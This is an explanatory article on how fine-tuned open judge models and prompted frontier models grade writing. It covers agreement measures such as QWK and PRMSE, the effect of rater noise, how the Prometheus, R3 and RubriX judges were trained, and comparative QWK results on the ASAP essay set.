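# Fine-tuned open evaluator models and prompted frontier models as judges of writing

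## What are the two kinds of judge, and how is their agreement with people measured?

Automated writing assessment is the use of software to grade or rank writing, either in place of a human reader or alongside one. It began with school essays. In 1966 Ellis Page described Project Essay Grade, a program that predicted a human rater's score from surface features such as word count, sentence length and punctuation. Testing organisations later built richer systems on the same principle. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) recounts that these systems matched human raters well on the kinds of writing they were trained on, but often did worse on other kinds. Large language models, which became widely available in late 2022, are general-purpose and can grade an essay without being trained for the task. People now use the same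 techniques to grade stories, arguments and chatbot answers, including text that other software wrote.

There are two kinds of software judge. A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model that is given grading instructions in words. It is usually a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, which its developer typically offers only as a paid service. A fine-tuned judge is a model that has been trained further on texts with scores or preferences attached. It is usually much smaller and often open, meaning that anyone can download its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and train it again.

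### One essay, two judges

A researcher has an essay by an American ninth-grader that two trained raters have already scored, and wants to know whether software would give it the same score. The essay comes from the Automated Student Assessment Prize (ASAP), a public collection that covers eight writing tasks and is a standard test in this field.

A prompted judge scores writing by following instructions in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Zhang, Su and Liu (2026), in *Decision-Level Ordinal Modeling for Multimodal Essay Scoring with Large Language Models*, print a typical template, which specifies the quality to score (such as organisation), includes the rubric and the essay, and asks for a single number from the rubric and no other text. They wrote it for a model that they later fine-tuned, but a frontier model can use it unchanged. The model predicts the text that follows the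 prompt, and a small program extracts the score from the reply. Unless the user adds graded examples, only the rubric adapts the model to a particular exam, so a new exam needs only new instructions. Zhang and colleagues point out that the score for the same essay can shift with the wording of the instructions and with how the software samples the reply. According to Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a common remedy is to set the sampling temperature, which controls randomness, to zero.

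Suppose the fine-tuned judge is BERT, an encoder model, which reads a text in both directions and condenses it into a list of numbers. Before it scores the ninth-grader's essay, a developer trains it on hundreds of other essays on the same writing task (ASAP has between 723 and 1,805 per task), along with their human scores. After each batch, the training procedure adjusts the model's weights to shrink the squared gap between its output and the human scores. The trained model condenses the ninth-grader's essay in the same way, and a final layer turns the result into a score. Some versions instead produce one number for each possible score and choose the score with the largest number. The rubric need not appear anywhere, since the model learns its standard from the examples. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (Uto, 2026) explains that a model that minimises squared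 error is estimating the average score that raters would give to an essay like this one.

The two kinds of judge differ in whether the model's weights have been changed by training on scored examples. The form of the output does not distinguish them, because a fine-tuned model can also write its score as text. One of the models in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues does this, as does Prometheus, an open model trained to give verdicts against a rubric.

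### Scoring one text or comparing two

Both examples so far use pointwise scoring, in which the judge scores one text without seeing any other. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two texts and picks the better one. Lambert reprints a well-known pairwise prompt written for MT-Bench, a test of chat assistants. It tells the model to compare the two answers and explain its comparison, then output A, B or, for a tie, C. The model is also told to ignore the answers' order and length.

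Fine-tuned judges usually handle pairs in a different way. A scalar reward model reads each text separately and outputs one number for each, $r_1$ and $r_2$. The probability that people prefer the first text is then

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

Equal outputs give a probability of one half, and a lead of one point gives about 0.73. Because the prediction depends only on the gap between the two outputs, adding ten to every output would not change it. An output of 3.2 from such a model may look like a grade, but it doesn't correspond to a level of any rubric.

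Pointwise scores can be turned into comparisons by checking which text scored higher, though on a four-point scale many pairs will tie. Turning comparisons into grades takes more work, because each text has to be compared with many others, or at least with a few whose grades are already known. Essay-scoring research is mostly pointwise because exams need grades. Where no accepted rubric exists, as with short stories, it is easier to ask people which of two texts they prefer.

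### Three measures of agreement

The usual measure for pairwise judging is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the judge and the human pick the same text. Random guessing scores 50% on average, so 60% is only modestly better than chance.

For scores, researchers mostly report Pearson correlation or quadratic weighted kappa (QWK). Pearson correlation, written $r$, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the judge's scores rise and fall with the human's along a straight line. Scoring consistently higher than the human, or over a narrower range, does not in itself lower it. QWK measures agreement on the scores themselves and penalises each disagreement by the square of its size. Doewes, Kurdhi and Saxena, in *Evaluating Quadratic Weighted Kappa as the Standard Performance Metric*, describe it as the metric commonly used for essay scoring. Of the 65 studies of prompted and other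 generative models in Li and colleagues' synthesis, 38 contributed a QWK figure and 22 a correlation.

The formula for a scale with $K$ levels is

$$\text{QWK} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,E_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{(i-j)^2}{(K-1)^2}$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is the number of texts that the human scored $i$ and the judge scored $j$. $E_{ij}$ is the number expected if the judge had assigned the same set of scores at random. *Get It Scored Using AutoSAS* (2020), a paper on scoring short answers, calculates $E$ by multiplying the number of texts the human scored $i$ by the number the judge scored $j$. This product must then be divided by the total number of texts so that $O$ and $E$ have the same total. The statistic is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

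A small example shows what the squared penalty does. On a scale of 1 to 4, a human scores four essays 1, 2, 3 and 4. Judge A gives them 1, 2, 3 and 3, and Judge B gives them 1, 2, 3 and 1. Each judge matches the human on three of the four essays.

Judge A misses only one score, by one point, so the numerator is 1/9. The denominator comes from pairing every human score with every score that judge A gave. The sixteen squared differences add up to 32. Dividing by the four essays gives 8, and dividing that by $(K-1)^2 = 9$ gives 8/9. QWK is therefore 1 − 1/8, or 0.875. Judge B also misses only one score, but by three points, so the numerator is 9/9. The denominator is 10/9, and QWK is 1 − 9/10, or 0.10.

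| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores (human: 1, 2, 3, 4) | 1, 2, 3, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 1 |
| Exact matches | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Pairs in the human's order | 5 of 6, one tie | 3 of 6, one tie |
| Pearson correlation | 0.94 | 0.13 |
| QWK | 0.875 | 0.10 |

Pearson correlation and QWK differ when a judge ranks essays well but grades on a different scale from the human. If the example had a fifth level and a third judge gave 2, 3, 4 and 5, its correlation with the human would be 1, but every score would be wrong and its QWK would be 0.71. According to Uto's formula, QWK is approximately $r$ multiplied by a factor that equals 1 when the judge's scores have the same mean and spread as the human's, and is below 1 otherwise. A fine-tuned judge has learned the scale from hundreds of examples, whereas a prompted judge has only the rubric's wording, so its QWK may be lower just because it grades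 too harshly or generously. A user with a few dozen graded essays could correct much of this by rescaling the judge's scores, but a low correlation is harder to fix.

QWK also behaves oddly when most texts get the same score. Suppose a human gives nine essays a 3 and one essay a 4. A judge that gives all ten a 3 matches the human nine times but has a QWK of 0. A judge that gives a single 4 to the wrong essay still matches eight times, and its QWK is −0.11. If it gives the 4 to the right essay, its QWK is 1. In *Quadratic Weighted Kappa Is Not Enough for Evaluating Automated Essay Scoring Models*, Albatarni and Elsayed show that QWK can be unstable or misleading under such conditions by varying the size of the dataset, the balance of scores and the range of the scale. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025), a study of graduate students' English in which both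 people and models clustered their scores near the middle, supplements QWK with the share of scores that fall within one point of each other. This measure is a sensible addition but a lenient one, because all three judges in the ten-essay example would get 100%.

### Whose judgement the labels record

Each of these measures compares a judge with a label, and the word "human" covers labels of very different origin.

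Trained exam raters practice using a written rubric before they apply it. In ELLIPSE, a collection of essays by learners of English, two such raters, chosen at random from a pool of 26, scored each essay. Their scores measure how well an essay meets the rubric, which is narrower than how good the essay is.

Professional writers and editors typically judge literary prose by preference, without a shared rubric to make their ratings more consistent, so a model judge that agrees with one novelist may well disagree with another.

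Crowd votes come from many readers with no particular qualification. Individual votes are noisy, but averaging them can cancel out the noise. *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems* (Loukina, Madnani and colleagues, 2020) cites an earlier study of crowdsourced language tasks in which a system trained on labels from several non-experts outperformed, on average, one trained on a single expert's labels. Averaging cannot remove a bias that the whole crowd shares. If most voters favour longer or more familiar stories, the majority label will be biased towards them too.

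Some datasets contain no human judgement, because another model wrote the scores. Lambert notes that many developers began using prompted models to create preference data. Such labels are cheap and very consistent, but they can be consistent without being accurate. In *Beyond correlation*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) asked Claude 3 Sonnet twenty times whether one sentence follows from another. Its answers agreed with each other at 0.96 and with the human majority at 0.72, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Models tend to repeat the same mistakes, unlike tired human raters. A judge that scores well against labels written by GPT-4 has therefore shown that it can imitate GPT-4, but its agreement with people is unknown until somebody collects human scores.

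### What disagreement between raters does to the figures

Even trained raters often differ over the same essay, and this puts a limit on the agreement that any judge can show. Uto works out the limit with classical test theory, the standard statistical account of test scores. Each rater's score is treated as a sum:

$$X = T + \varepsilon$$

$T$ is the essay's true score, the average over the whole population of such raters, and $\varepsilon$ is that rater's error on that essay. Nobody observes $T$, so researchers compare the judge with the average of two raters' scores. That average still contains some error, so even a judge that predicted $T$ exactly would not agree with it perfectly. The judge's highest possible correlation is the square root of the averaged score's reliability, which is the share of that score's variance that comes from $T$. If the judge also matches the mean and spread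 of the averaged scores, its highest possible QWK is about the same.

If half the variance in a single rater's scores is error, averaging two raters halves the error variance and gives a reliability of two thirds, the square root of which is 0.816. ELLIPSE is very close to this case. Two raters there agree with each other at an average QWK of only 0.501 across six qualities of writing, and Uto puts the ceiling for a perfect judge at 0.816. In ASAP, where two raters agree at 0.754, the ceiling is 0.926.

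A judge can therefore agree with the average of several raters' scores more closely than two raters agree with each other, because averaging cancels part of the noise in individual scores. Many papers nonetheless treat agreement between two raters as the upper limit. Uto adds an intermediate target, the QWK that a judge would reach if it erred as much as one human rater, which is 0.805 on ASAP and 0.577 on ELLIPSE. A judge may exceed the agreement between two raters and still fall short of this target. The derivation assumes that raters err independently, and Uto warns that the real ceiling may be lower if they lean the same way on the same essays.

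Noise in human ratings lowers the agreement between two raters much faster than it lowers a good judge's agreement with people, so it is easy to claim that a judge is "as good as a human" on noisy data. In Uto's simulations of ratings from 0 to 10, agreement is 0.990 for a perfect judge and 0.985 for a pair of careful raters. With very careless raters, it drops to 0.797 for the perfect judge and 0.482 for the pair.

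Elangovan and colleagues show that disagreement among annotators can also make mediocre judges look good. On the sentence task, the human annotators agreed with one another at 0.70 overall and the model agreed with their majority at 0.72, so the model appeared to be at least their equal. It seemed far ahead of them on the items where at least one of the five annotators dissented, because when two people disagree, even an answer picked at random cannot agree with them less than they agree with each other. On the 58% of items where all five gave the same answer, human agreement was 1.00 by construction and the model reached 0.83, so it missed some of the items with the clearest right answers. The paper finds the same pattern in ratings of summaries and in votes on chatbot answers. None of its data comes from student essays, but the mechanism does not depend on the kind of text.

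Label noise also makes comparisons between datasets unreliable. Loukina and colleagues at the Educational Testing Service simulated 10,000 responses with known true scores, 200 raters of varying reliability, and 25 scoring systems. When they kept one system's scores fixed and changed only the raters, its mean correlation was 0.69 with the average of two raters with low agreement and 0.86 with the average of two with high agreement. A reader who saw those figures in separate papers would naturally conclude that the second paper had the better system.

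The obvious correction is to subtract: take the agreement between two humans, take away the agreement between human and machine, and compare the remainders. Loukina and colleagues tried this and found that some nearly perfect systems then ranked below middling ones. They recommend a measure named proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE), which estimates how well the machine predicts the true score:

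$$\text{PRMSE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(S - T)^2\right]}{\sigma_T^2}$$

$S$ is the machine's score and $\sigma_T^2$ is the variance of the true scores, $T$. $T$ can't be observed, but its variance and the size of the raters' errors can be estimated if two randomly chosen raters have scored at least some of the same texts. *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026) reports this measure alongside QWK for the same reason. The measure can't be computed for datasets with only one score per text, and most of the literature still reports QWK or a plain correlation.

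Uto's results for a fine-tuned BERT judge show that raw agreement figures are not enough to compare its performance across datasets. Its average QWK is much higher on ASAP (0.752) than on ELLIPSE (0.538). Relative to the agreement between two human raters, however, it does better on ELLIPSE, where it exceeds their 0.501, than on ASAP, where it falls just short of their 0.754. Relative to the theoretical ceiling, it does better on ASAP again, with a gap of 0.17 compared with 0.28 on ELLIPSE. Fixed thresholds have the same problem. Testing specialists often ask for a QWK of at least 0.70 between machine and human, but ELLIPSE's human raters don't reach that level with each other.

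The published figures for language models vary even more than this. Li and colleagues found QWK values from 0.00 to 0.97, and within one of the studies they covered, values ranged from 0.03 to 0.59 across different models, prompts and datasets. Some papers reported an average and others only their best result, and Li and colleagues chose not to compute an overall mean. Comparing a fine-tuned judge's score from one paper with a prompted judge's score from another therefore gives very little evidence about which is better. Both judges need to grade the same texts and be compared against the same labels with the same measure.

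## How is an open model trained to judge writing?

To train an open model as a judge, a developer needs texts that people or a frontier model have already judged, and a loss function, which measures how far the model's verdicts are from the given ones. Training adjusts the model to reduce that gap. The developer also chooses what the judge outputs, which can be a bare number, a level of a rubric, or written feedback that ends in a score. In 2023 a group led by researchers at KAIST, a Korean university, released Prometheus, one of the first open judges to write feedback. Several later judges reuse its training data.

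### Prometheus: training data made to order

In 2023, researchers who wanted software to grade text against their own rubric generally used GPT-4. In *Prometheus*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) objected that grading a batch of models on 1,000 test items could cost more than $2,000, that nobody outside OpenAI could inspect GPT-4, and that the company could change it without notice, making results hard to reproduce. They wanted an open model that could do the same job.

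The Feedback Collection is a set of 100,000 graded responses, generated with GPT-4, for training a model to judge writing under many different rubrics. Researchers first wrote 50 rubrics by hand, each with a criterion (for instance, whether a non-expert could understand the answer) and a description of what earns each score from 1 to 5. They then showed GPT-4 four of these at a time and asked for new ones until they had 1,000. For each rubric, GPT-4 wrote 20 instructions that a user might give a chatbot, each with a reference answer worth a 5. Finally, it wrote five responses to each instruction, one for every score, with feedback explaining the score.

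GPT-4 wrote each response to earn a score named in the prompt, so the label records the quality it was asked for, not a judgment of the finished response. This let the researchers collect exactly 20,000 responses at each score, which keeps the judge from learning to favour a score because it is more common. They also told GPT-4 to match the length of each reference answer so that the judge would not learn that longer is better.

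The starting model is Llama 2 Chat, an open chat model from Meta, in versions with 7 and 13 billion weights. It reads the instruction, the response, the rubric and the reference answer, and learns to write GPT-4's feedback followed by the score. The loss at each word is the usual one for language models, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that word in GPT-4's text. The score is one word at the end of a paragraph, so most of the training goes into reproducing the feedback.

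Training the model to write feedback as well as a score improves its scores. On test responses that GPT-4 had generated in the same way for new rubrics, the 7-billion-parameter version's scores correlated with the intended ones at 0.847. A version trained to give only the score reached 0.673. Leaving out the rubric lowered the correlation from 0.847 to 0.745, and leaving out the reference answer lowered it to 0.626, the largest drop. Kim and colleagues suggest that a reference answer saves the model from having to work out a good answer itself. An examiner could write a reference essay for each exam task, but a short story has no equivalent.

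### How Prometheus compared with GPT-4

As a small check against human judgment, Kim and colleagues had nine crowd workers score 45 responses, each with its own rubric. The responses came from the researchers' own test set and two sets of chatbot answers, leaving out mathematics and coding. The 13-billion-parameter version correlated with the human scores at 0.897, GPT-4 at 0.882, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a cheaper OpenAI model, at 0.392. The sample is too small to rank the first two, since the 95% confidence interval around 0.897 runs from about 0.82 to 0.94, but it is large enough to put both ahead of GPT-3.5 Turbo on these items.

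Three of the workers also compared the written feedback of Prometheus and GPT-4, and preferred Prometheus's 58.62% of the time. They rejected GPT-4's feedback mostly for being too general and Prometheus's mostly for being too critical. Their preference is weak evidence of accuracy. In one printed example, a chatbot had to work out which way a man was facing just after sunrise if a pole's shadow fell to his right. GPT-4's feedback contained the correct answer, south, but the workers marked it down for being abstract. Prometheus's feedback was longer and harsher, and gave the wrong answer, west.

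The paper's larger tests of scoring measure agreement with GPT-4. On the researchers' own test set with new rubrics, the 13-billion Prometheus correlated with the intended scores at 0.860. GPT-4 reached only 0.743 when it graded the same responses, so the trained model reproduced GPT-4's labels better than GPT-4 did. On three outside sets of chatbot answers, which GPT-4 had scored in the ordinary way, Prometheus's correlation fell to about 0.47. GPT-4's correlations there were between 0.835 and 0.952, but they compare GPT-4 with a second run of itself, so any other judge was bound to do worse. The fall from 0.86 to 0.47 is more informative because it shows how much the imitation depended on familiar material. Kim and colleagues suspect that the style of the instructions caused the drop, since they are long and detailed in the training data but often a single short question in the outside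 sets.

*Prometheus 2* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024), by much of the same team, made a larger comparison with human scores. It used FLASK, a set of 2,000 chatbot answers that people had scored on qualities such as readability and logical correctness. The table shows the correlations on FLASK beside those on Prometheus's own test set.

| Judge | With GPT-4's intended scores (Prometheus's test set) | With human scores (FLASK) |
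|---|---|---|
| Prometheus 13B (fine-tuned) | 0.860 | 0.449 |
| Prometheus 2 8x7B (fine-tuned) | 0.898 | 0.555 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, the base of Prometheus 2 (prompted) | 0.673 | 0.420 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (prompted) | 0.594 | 0.450 |
| Claude 3 Opus (prompted) | 0.788 | 0.573 |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version (prompted) | 0.753 | 0.679 |

Both fine-tuned judges agree with human scores much less than GPT-4 does, although they beat it in the first column of figures. The original Prometheus does no better against human scores than GPT-3.5 Turbo, which it had beaten by 0.897 to 0.392 on the 45 items. Some of that earlier lead may have come from the items, because responses that GPT-4 wrote to deserve a 1, a 3 or a 5 are probably easier to tell apart than ordinary chatbot answers. Still, training on GPT-4's labels raised Mixtral's agreement with human scores from 0.420 to 0.555, nearly level with Claude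 3 Opus.

### What later open judges changed

The first Prometheus learned only to score responses one at a time. For its successor, Kim and colleagues built pairwise data out of the responses they already had. GPT-4 had written five to each instruction, so any two of them make a pair, and the one with the higher intended score counts as the better. GPT-4 then supplied new feedback comparing the two. The team trained one copy of the base model on scores and another on pairs, and merged the copies into a single judge. In the simplest version, merging is a weighted average of the two sets of weights:

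$$\theta = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{scores}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{pairs}}$$

With Mixtral as the base, the merged judge, which used a more elaborate variant of the formula, had an average correlation of 0.670 with GPT-4 across three sets of chatbot answers. The average was 0.595 for a judge trained on both kinds of data together and 0.625 for one trained on scores alone. The team could not fully explain why merging worked so well. They also acknowledged that the judge can only give a score from 1 to 5 or choose between two texts. An examiner with a six-level rubric would have to adapt the judge, but could simply describe the six levels in a frontier model's prompt.

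*M-Prometheus* (Pombal, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) extended the recipe to other languages and used a newer base, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family of open models. The team kept the 1,000 rubrics but had Claude 3.5 Sonnet generate the new material because they found its writing more fluent than GPT-4's outside English. Half of the new scoring examples have no reference answer, so the judge also learns to score without one. They also added 80,000 translations, which Claude produced at five intended levels of quality.

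The literary translation test is the most relevant to writing, because it uses human ratings of passages from books. It measures agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The 14-billion-parameter M-Prometheus scored 0.479, GPT-4o (November 2024 version) 0.394, and the base model without the training 0.311. Training on similar material seems to have helped here too. In trials with a 7-billion-parameter model, the version trained on the translation examples scored 0.422, and the best version without them scored 0.337. The raters were students, however, and judging how well a translation conveys its source is a narrower task than judging how good a story is. On RewardBench, a general test of choosing between chatbot answers, GPT-4o scored 86% and M-Prometheus 80%.

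By 2025 some developers were using frontier models to supply reasoning for existing labels. For *R3*, Anugraha, Tang and colleagues (2025) picked 20,000 varied examples from 45 public datasets and had DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, reason through each one and give a verdict. They kept the roughly 14,000 examples where R1's verdict matched the dataset's label. They then removed those that a small model got right five times out of five, which left about 4,000 harder ones. The reasoning mattered most. Without it, their 14-billion-parameter judge fell from 83.5% to 71.2% on RM-Bench, a test of choosing the better of two chatbot answers. But much of RM-Bench is mathematics and code, where reasoning can expose clear errors, so the result may not carry over to prose. In the chat category, the closest to ordinary writing, training on the larger set raised the accuracy of the two smaller Qwen3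 models but lowered that of the 14-billion-parameter one from 76.4% to 73.4%.

Salesforce's researchers instead used a large dataset in *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (2025), training judges with 8 and 20 billion weights on 2.5 million examples, with a focus on reasoning. *Open Rubric System* (2026) makes a case for not training the judge. It leaves the weights of Qwen3, an open model with 235 billion weights, unchanged and refines only the instructions from which the model builds its rubrics. On a set of Chinese chatbot comparisons, this judge picked the preferred answer 82.3% of the time, compared with 79.6% for the best open scalar reward model. An open model can therefore also serve as a prompted judge, if the user has the hardware to run one of that size.

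### Scalar reward models

Reward models began as part of chatbot training. In the procedure Lambert describes, people compare a chatbot's answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model can also be used on its own as a judge.

To build a scalar reward model, a developer takes a language model and replaces its last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. The training data are pairs of texts in which somebody preferred one, the winner $w$, to the other, the loser $l$. The loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, which is also the source of the preference formula in the previous section. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the person actually made:

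$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln P(w \succ l) = -\ln \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_w - r_l)}}$$

If the model gives the winner 2.0 and the loser 1.0, the one-point lead again gives a predicted preference of 0.73, so the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the scores were reversed, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31. Equal scores would give a loss of 0.69. The training step then raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's. The strength of this adjustment equals the probability the model gave to the wrong choice, which is 0.27 with the original scores and 0.73 with the reversed ones, so the model learns most from the pairs it gets wrong.

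Readers often disagree about which text in a pair is better. If 73% of readers prefer the first of two stories, the average loss is lowest when the first story's score is 1.0 higher than the second's. A wider gap would increase the loss on the dissenting votes by more than it reduced the loss on the others. The gap therefore reflects how many readers would agree with the choice, not how much better the text is. If everybody slightly prefers a paragraph with its typing errors corrected, the gap grows very large. If six readers in ten love a daring story and four can't stand it, the gap settles at about 0.4.

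This kind of judge usually takes no rubric. Its standard is stored in its weights, so a teacher who wanted separate scores for organisation and grammar would need new comparisons for each. Anugraha and colleagues also complain that nobody can tell whether its output reflects helpfulness, correctness, coherence or some mixture.

### Encoder models and the form of the verdict

Exam data come with scores, so an essay scorer doesn't need pairs. The two versions of the BERT judge in the previous section, one with a single output (a regression head) and one with an output for each level (a classification head), behave differently where raters disagree. If 60% of essays of a certain kind received a 2 and 40% received a 4, a regression model trained with squared error learns to output 2.8, which rounds to 3, a score that no rater gave. A classification model learns probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and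 picks 2. That matches the rater's score for 60% of these essays, while a 3 never matches but has a smaller squared error on average.

The standard classification loss, cross-entropy, ignores the order of the levels. It looks only at the probability on the correct level, so putting the rest on a neighbouring level costs the same as putting it at the far end of the scale. Paramasivam and Rajkumar (2026), in *RubriX*, added a second term to correct this, the ranked probability score, which compares cumulative probabilities:

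$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RPS}} = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\left(P_k - \mathbf{1}[y \le k]\right)^2$$

Here $P_k$ is the predicted probability that the level is $k$ or lower, and the bracketed term is 1 if the true level $y$ is $k$ or lower and 0 otherwise. On a five-level rubric with a true level of 3, a judge that puts all its probability on level 4 gets a penalty of 0.25, and one that puts it all on level 1 gets 0.50.

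A conventional head is also tied to the scale on which it was trained. RubriX avoids this by taking the rubric as input. It uses the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 to convert the text and each level's description into separate vectors (lists of numbers), then gives the highest probability to the level whose vector is closest in direction to the text's. RubriX is fast because it writes nothing, but it never processes the text and the rubric together. Its developers at CobuildX acknowledge that this is a weakness when a verdict depends on checking a specific fact.

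On new rubrics from the same sources as its training data, RubriX chose the exact level 75.4% of the time, compared with 49.8% for the same Qwen3 model when only prompted. GPT-4 wrote most of those labels, because about three-quarters of the test items come from the Feedback Collection. RubriX lost most of its advantage when tested against human scores on ELLIPSE, the learners' essays from the previous section. It ranked the essays slightly better than the prompted Qwen3, with an average rank correlation of 0.515 against 0.485, but the prompted model chose the exact level more often. Jev, a commercial judge, ranked the essays better than either, with a correlation of 0.601.

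Prometheus, M-Prometheus and R3 are generative reward models, which give their verdicts as text. Users can read the models' reasons and put a new rubric straight into the prompt. But a written verdict isn't always the most accurate one. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of judging whether a response meets a criterion: reading the model's written verdict, comparing the probabilities it gives to "yes" and "no", and training a probe, a small classifier that works on the model's internal numbers. With a Qwen3 model of 1.7 billion weights, the probe agreed best with the labels. Small models may hold more information about quality than they can put into words, but the probe may equally have done better because it was the only one of the three methods to learn from labelled examples.

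### What a judge inherits from its labels

A judge learns the standards and shared biases of whoever labelled its training data. Anugraha and colleagues cite studies in which reward models favoured longer answers and overvalued the output of particular chatbots. They also cite evidence that language models prompted to judge favour their own writing. A judge trained on such a model's verdicts could pick up the same preference, although the Prometheus papers do not test for this. Kim and colleagues did not determine whether GPT-4 passes on a bias towards length to the models that learn from it, because none of their test responses were designed to expose one.

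The weak responses in the Feedback Collection are also GPT-4's imitations of weak writing. One of its test responses explains photosynthesis to a middle-school pupil, and both GPT-4 and Prometheus give it a 3 for clarity. The response is fluent and orderly, but its fault is using chemical formulas and words such as "chloroplasts". A weak essay by a ninth-grader is more likely to have broken sentences, missing evidence or no ending. A judge trained mostly on competent prose with one deliberate flaw may have learned little about how to score such an essay.

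R3's method uses labels from many sources, including humans, but its first filter removes every example where DeepSeek-R1 disagreed with the label. Many of these disagreements must have been errors, either in the dataset or by R1. Others could have been cases where people valued something that R1 did not, and a judge of literary writing would need those examples most.

Anugraha and colleagues' results also show that a judge can score well on a test because its training labels and the test labels share a source. On the Prometheus test set, which GPT-4 wrote, the 7-billion-parameter Prometheus 2 had the highest Kendall's tau of any judge they tried, at 0.79. GPT-5 mini, a far newer and more capable model from OpenAI, had the lowest, at 0.62. On rating the coherence of news summaries, Prometheus 2 scored 0.12 and GPT-5 mini 0.42. Prometheus 2's lead on the first task shows that it is better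 at imitating GPT-4, not that it agrees more with experts. A test with such labels even lowers a judge's score when the judge is right to disagree with GPT-4.

Very little of the training text was student essays or literary writing. The Feedback Collection consists of chatbot requests and responses, such as a city planner's question about traffic and pollution and the answer to it. R3 was trained on chat, reasoning, and classification tasks such as checking a summary against its article. Of RubriX's 34,261 training examples, 22,450 came from the Feedback Collection and 25 were student essays from a newer collection, ASAP 2.0. Some of the others are open-ended writing tasks that a language model generated. BERT-type scorers, by contrast, were trained only on essays, often on a single task. More recently, projects such as LitBench and WQRM have trained reward models on judgements of literary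 writing.

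## Which agrees better with human raters on student essays?

Fine-tuned judges agree better with human raters than prompted frontier models do in nearly every comparison on student essays so far. The gap is wide on ASAP, the essay collection with the most results. GPT-5.5, a frontier model from April 2026, did not close it. It is less clear how much of the gap comes from prompted models ranking essays badly and how much from their using the scale differently from the raters.

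### The essay collections

Most of the evidence comes from three public collections. ASAP contains essays by American pupils, who wrote arguments for two of its eight tasks, answers about a text they had read for four, and stories for two. TOEFL11 contains essays from the 2006 and 2007 sittings of the TOEFL, an English test that the Educational Testing Service (ETS) runs for university applicants. It has 1,100 essays by speakers of each of eleven first languages. ELLIPSE contains essays that learners of English in American schools wrote for a standardised test.

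| | ASAP | TOEFL11 | ELLIPSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | 12,978 | 12,100 | 6,483 |
| Writing tasks | 8 | 8 | 29 |
| School grades | 7 to 10 | none (university applicants) | 8 to 12 |
| Scale | differs by task, from 0–3 to 0–60 | low, medium or high | 1 to 5, in half points |
| QWK between two raters | 0.754 | not computable from the public data | 0.501 |

The published TOEFL11 scores are coarser than the ones the raters gave. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) reports that at least two trained raters scored each essay from 1 to 5. ETS averaged scores that were within a point of each other and called in a third rater when they were further apart. It published the results only as low (up to 2), medium (2.5 to 3.5) or high (4 and above). A judge's score of 2.5 therefore counts as exact agreement if the raters gave 3.5, but as wrong if they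 gave 2. A smaller ETS set, with 480 essays on two tasks, keeps the half-point scores.

### Prompted and fine-tuned judges on ASAP

*Beyond Score Prediction* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues at Alibaba Cloud, July 2026) has the broadest set of results. The researchers trained a small open model to score ASAP essays and compared it with ten results from prompted models and five from earlier fine-tuned models. They ran the DeepSeek and Qwen models themselves and took the other comparison figures from earlier papers, so the prompts and some details of the set-up differ between results.

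The table gives QWK. In tasks 3 to 6, students write answers about a text, which are scored on scales of four or five levels. The other four tasks ask for arguments or stories, and their scales have between 6 and 61 levels.

| Judge | Tasks 3–6 | Tasks 1, 2, 7 and 8 | All eight tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prompted** | | | |
| GPT-3.5, rubric and one example | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.313 |
| GPT-4, rubric | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.415 |
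| GPT-4, several examples | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.474 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.452 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, plain instructions | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.430 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, compares with both neighbouring scores | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.462 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, compares with the lower score only | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.471 |
| Qwen3.7-Max, plain instructions | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.446 |
| Qwen3.7-Max, compares with both neighbouring scores | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.473 |
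| Qwen3.7-Max, compares with the lower score only | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.506 |
| **Fine-tuned** | | | |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.738 |
| Dual-Process Model | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.716 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.720 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.789 |
| Rank-Then-Score | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.794 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, trained to reproduce scores | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.784 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, reinforcement learning on scores | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.802 |
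| Qwen3.5 9B, reinforcement learning on scores and feedback | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.803 |

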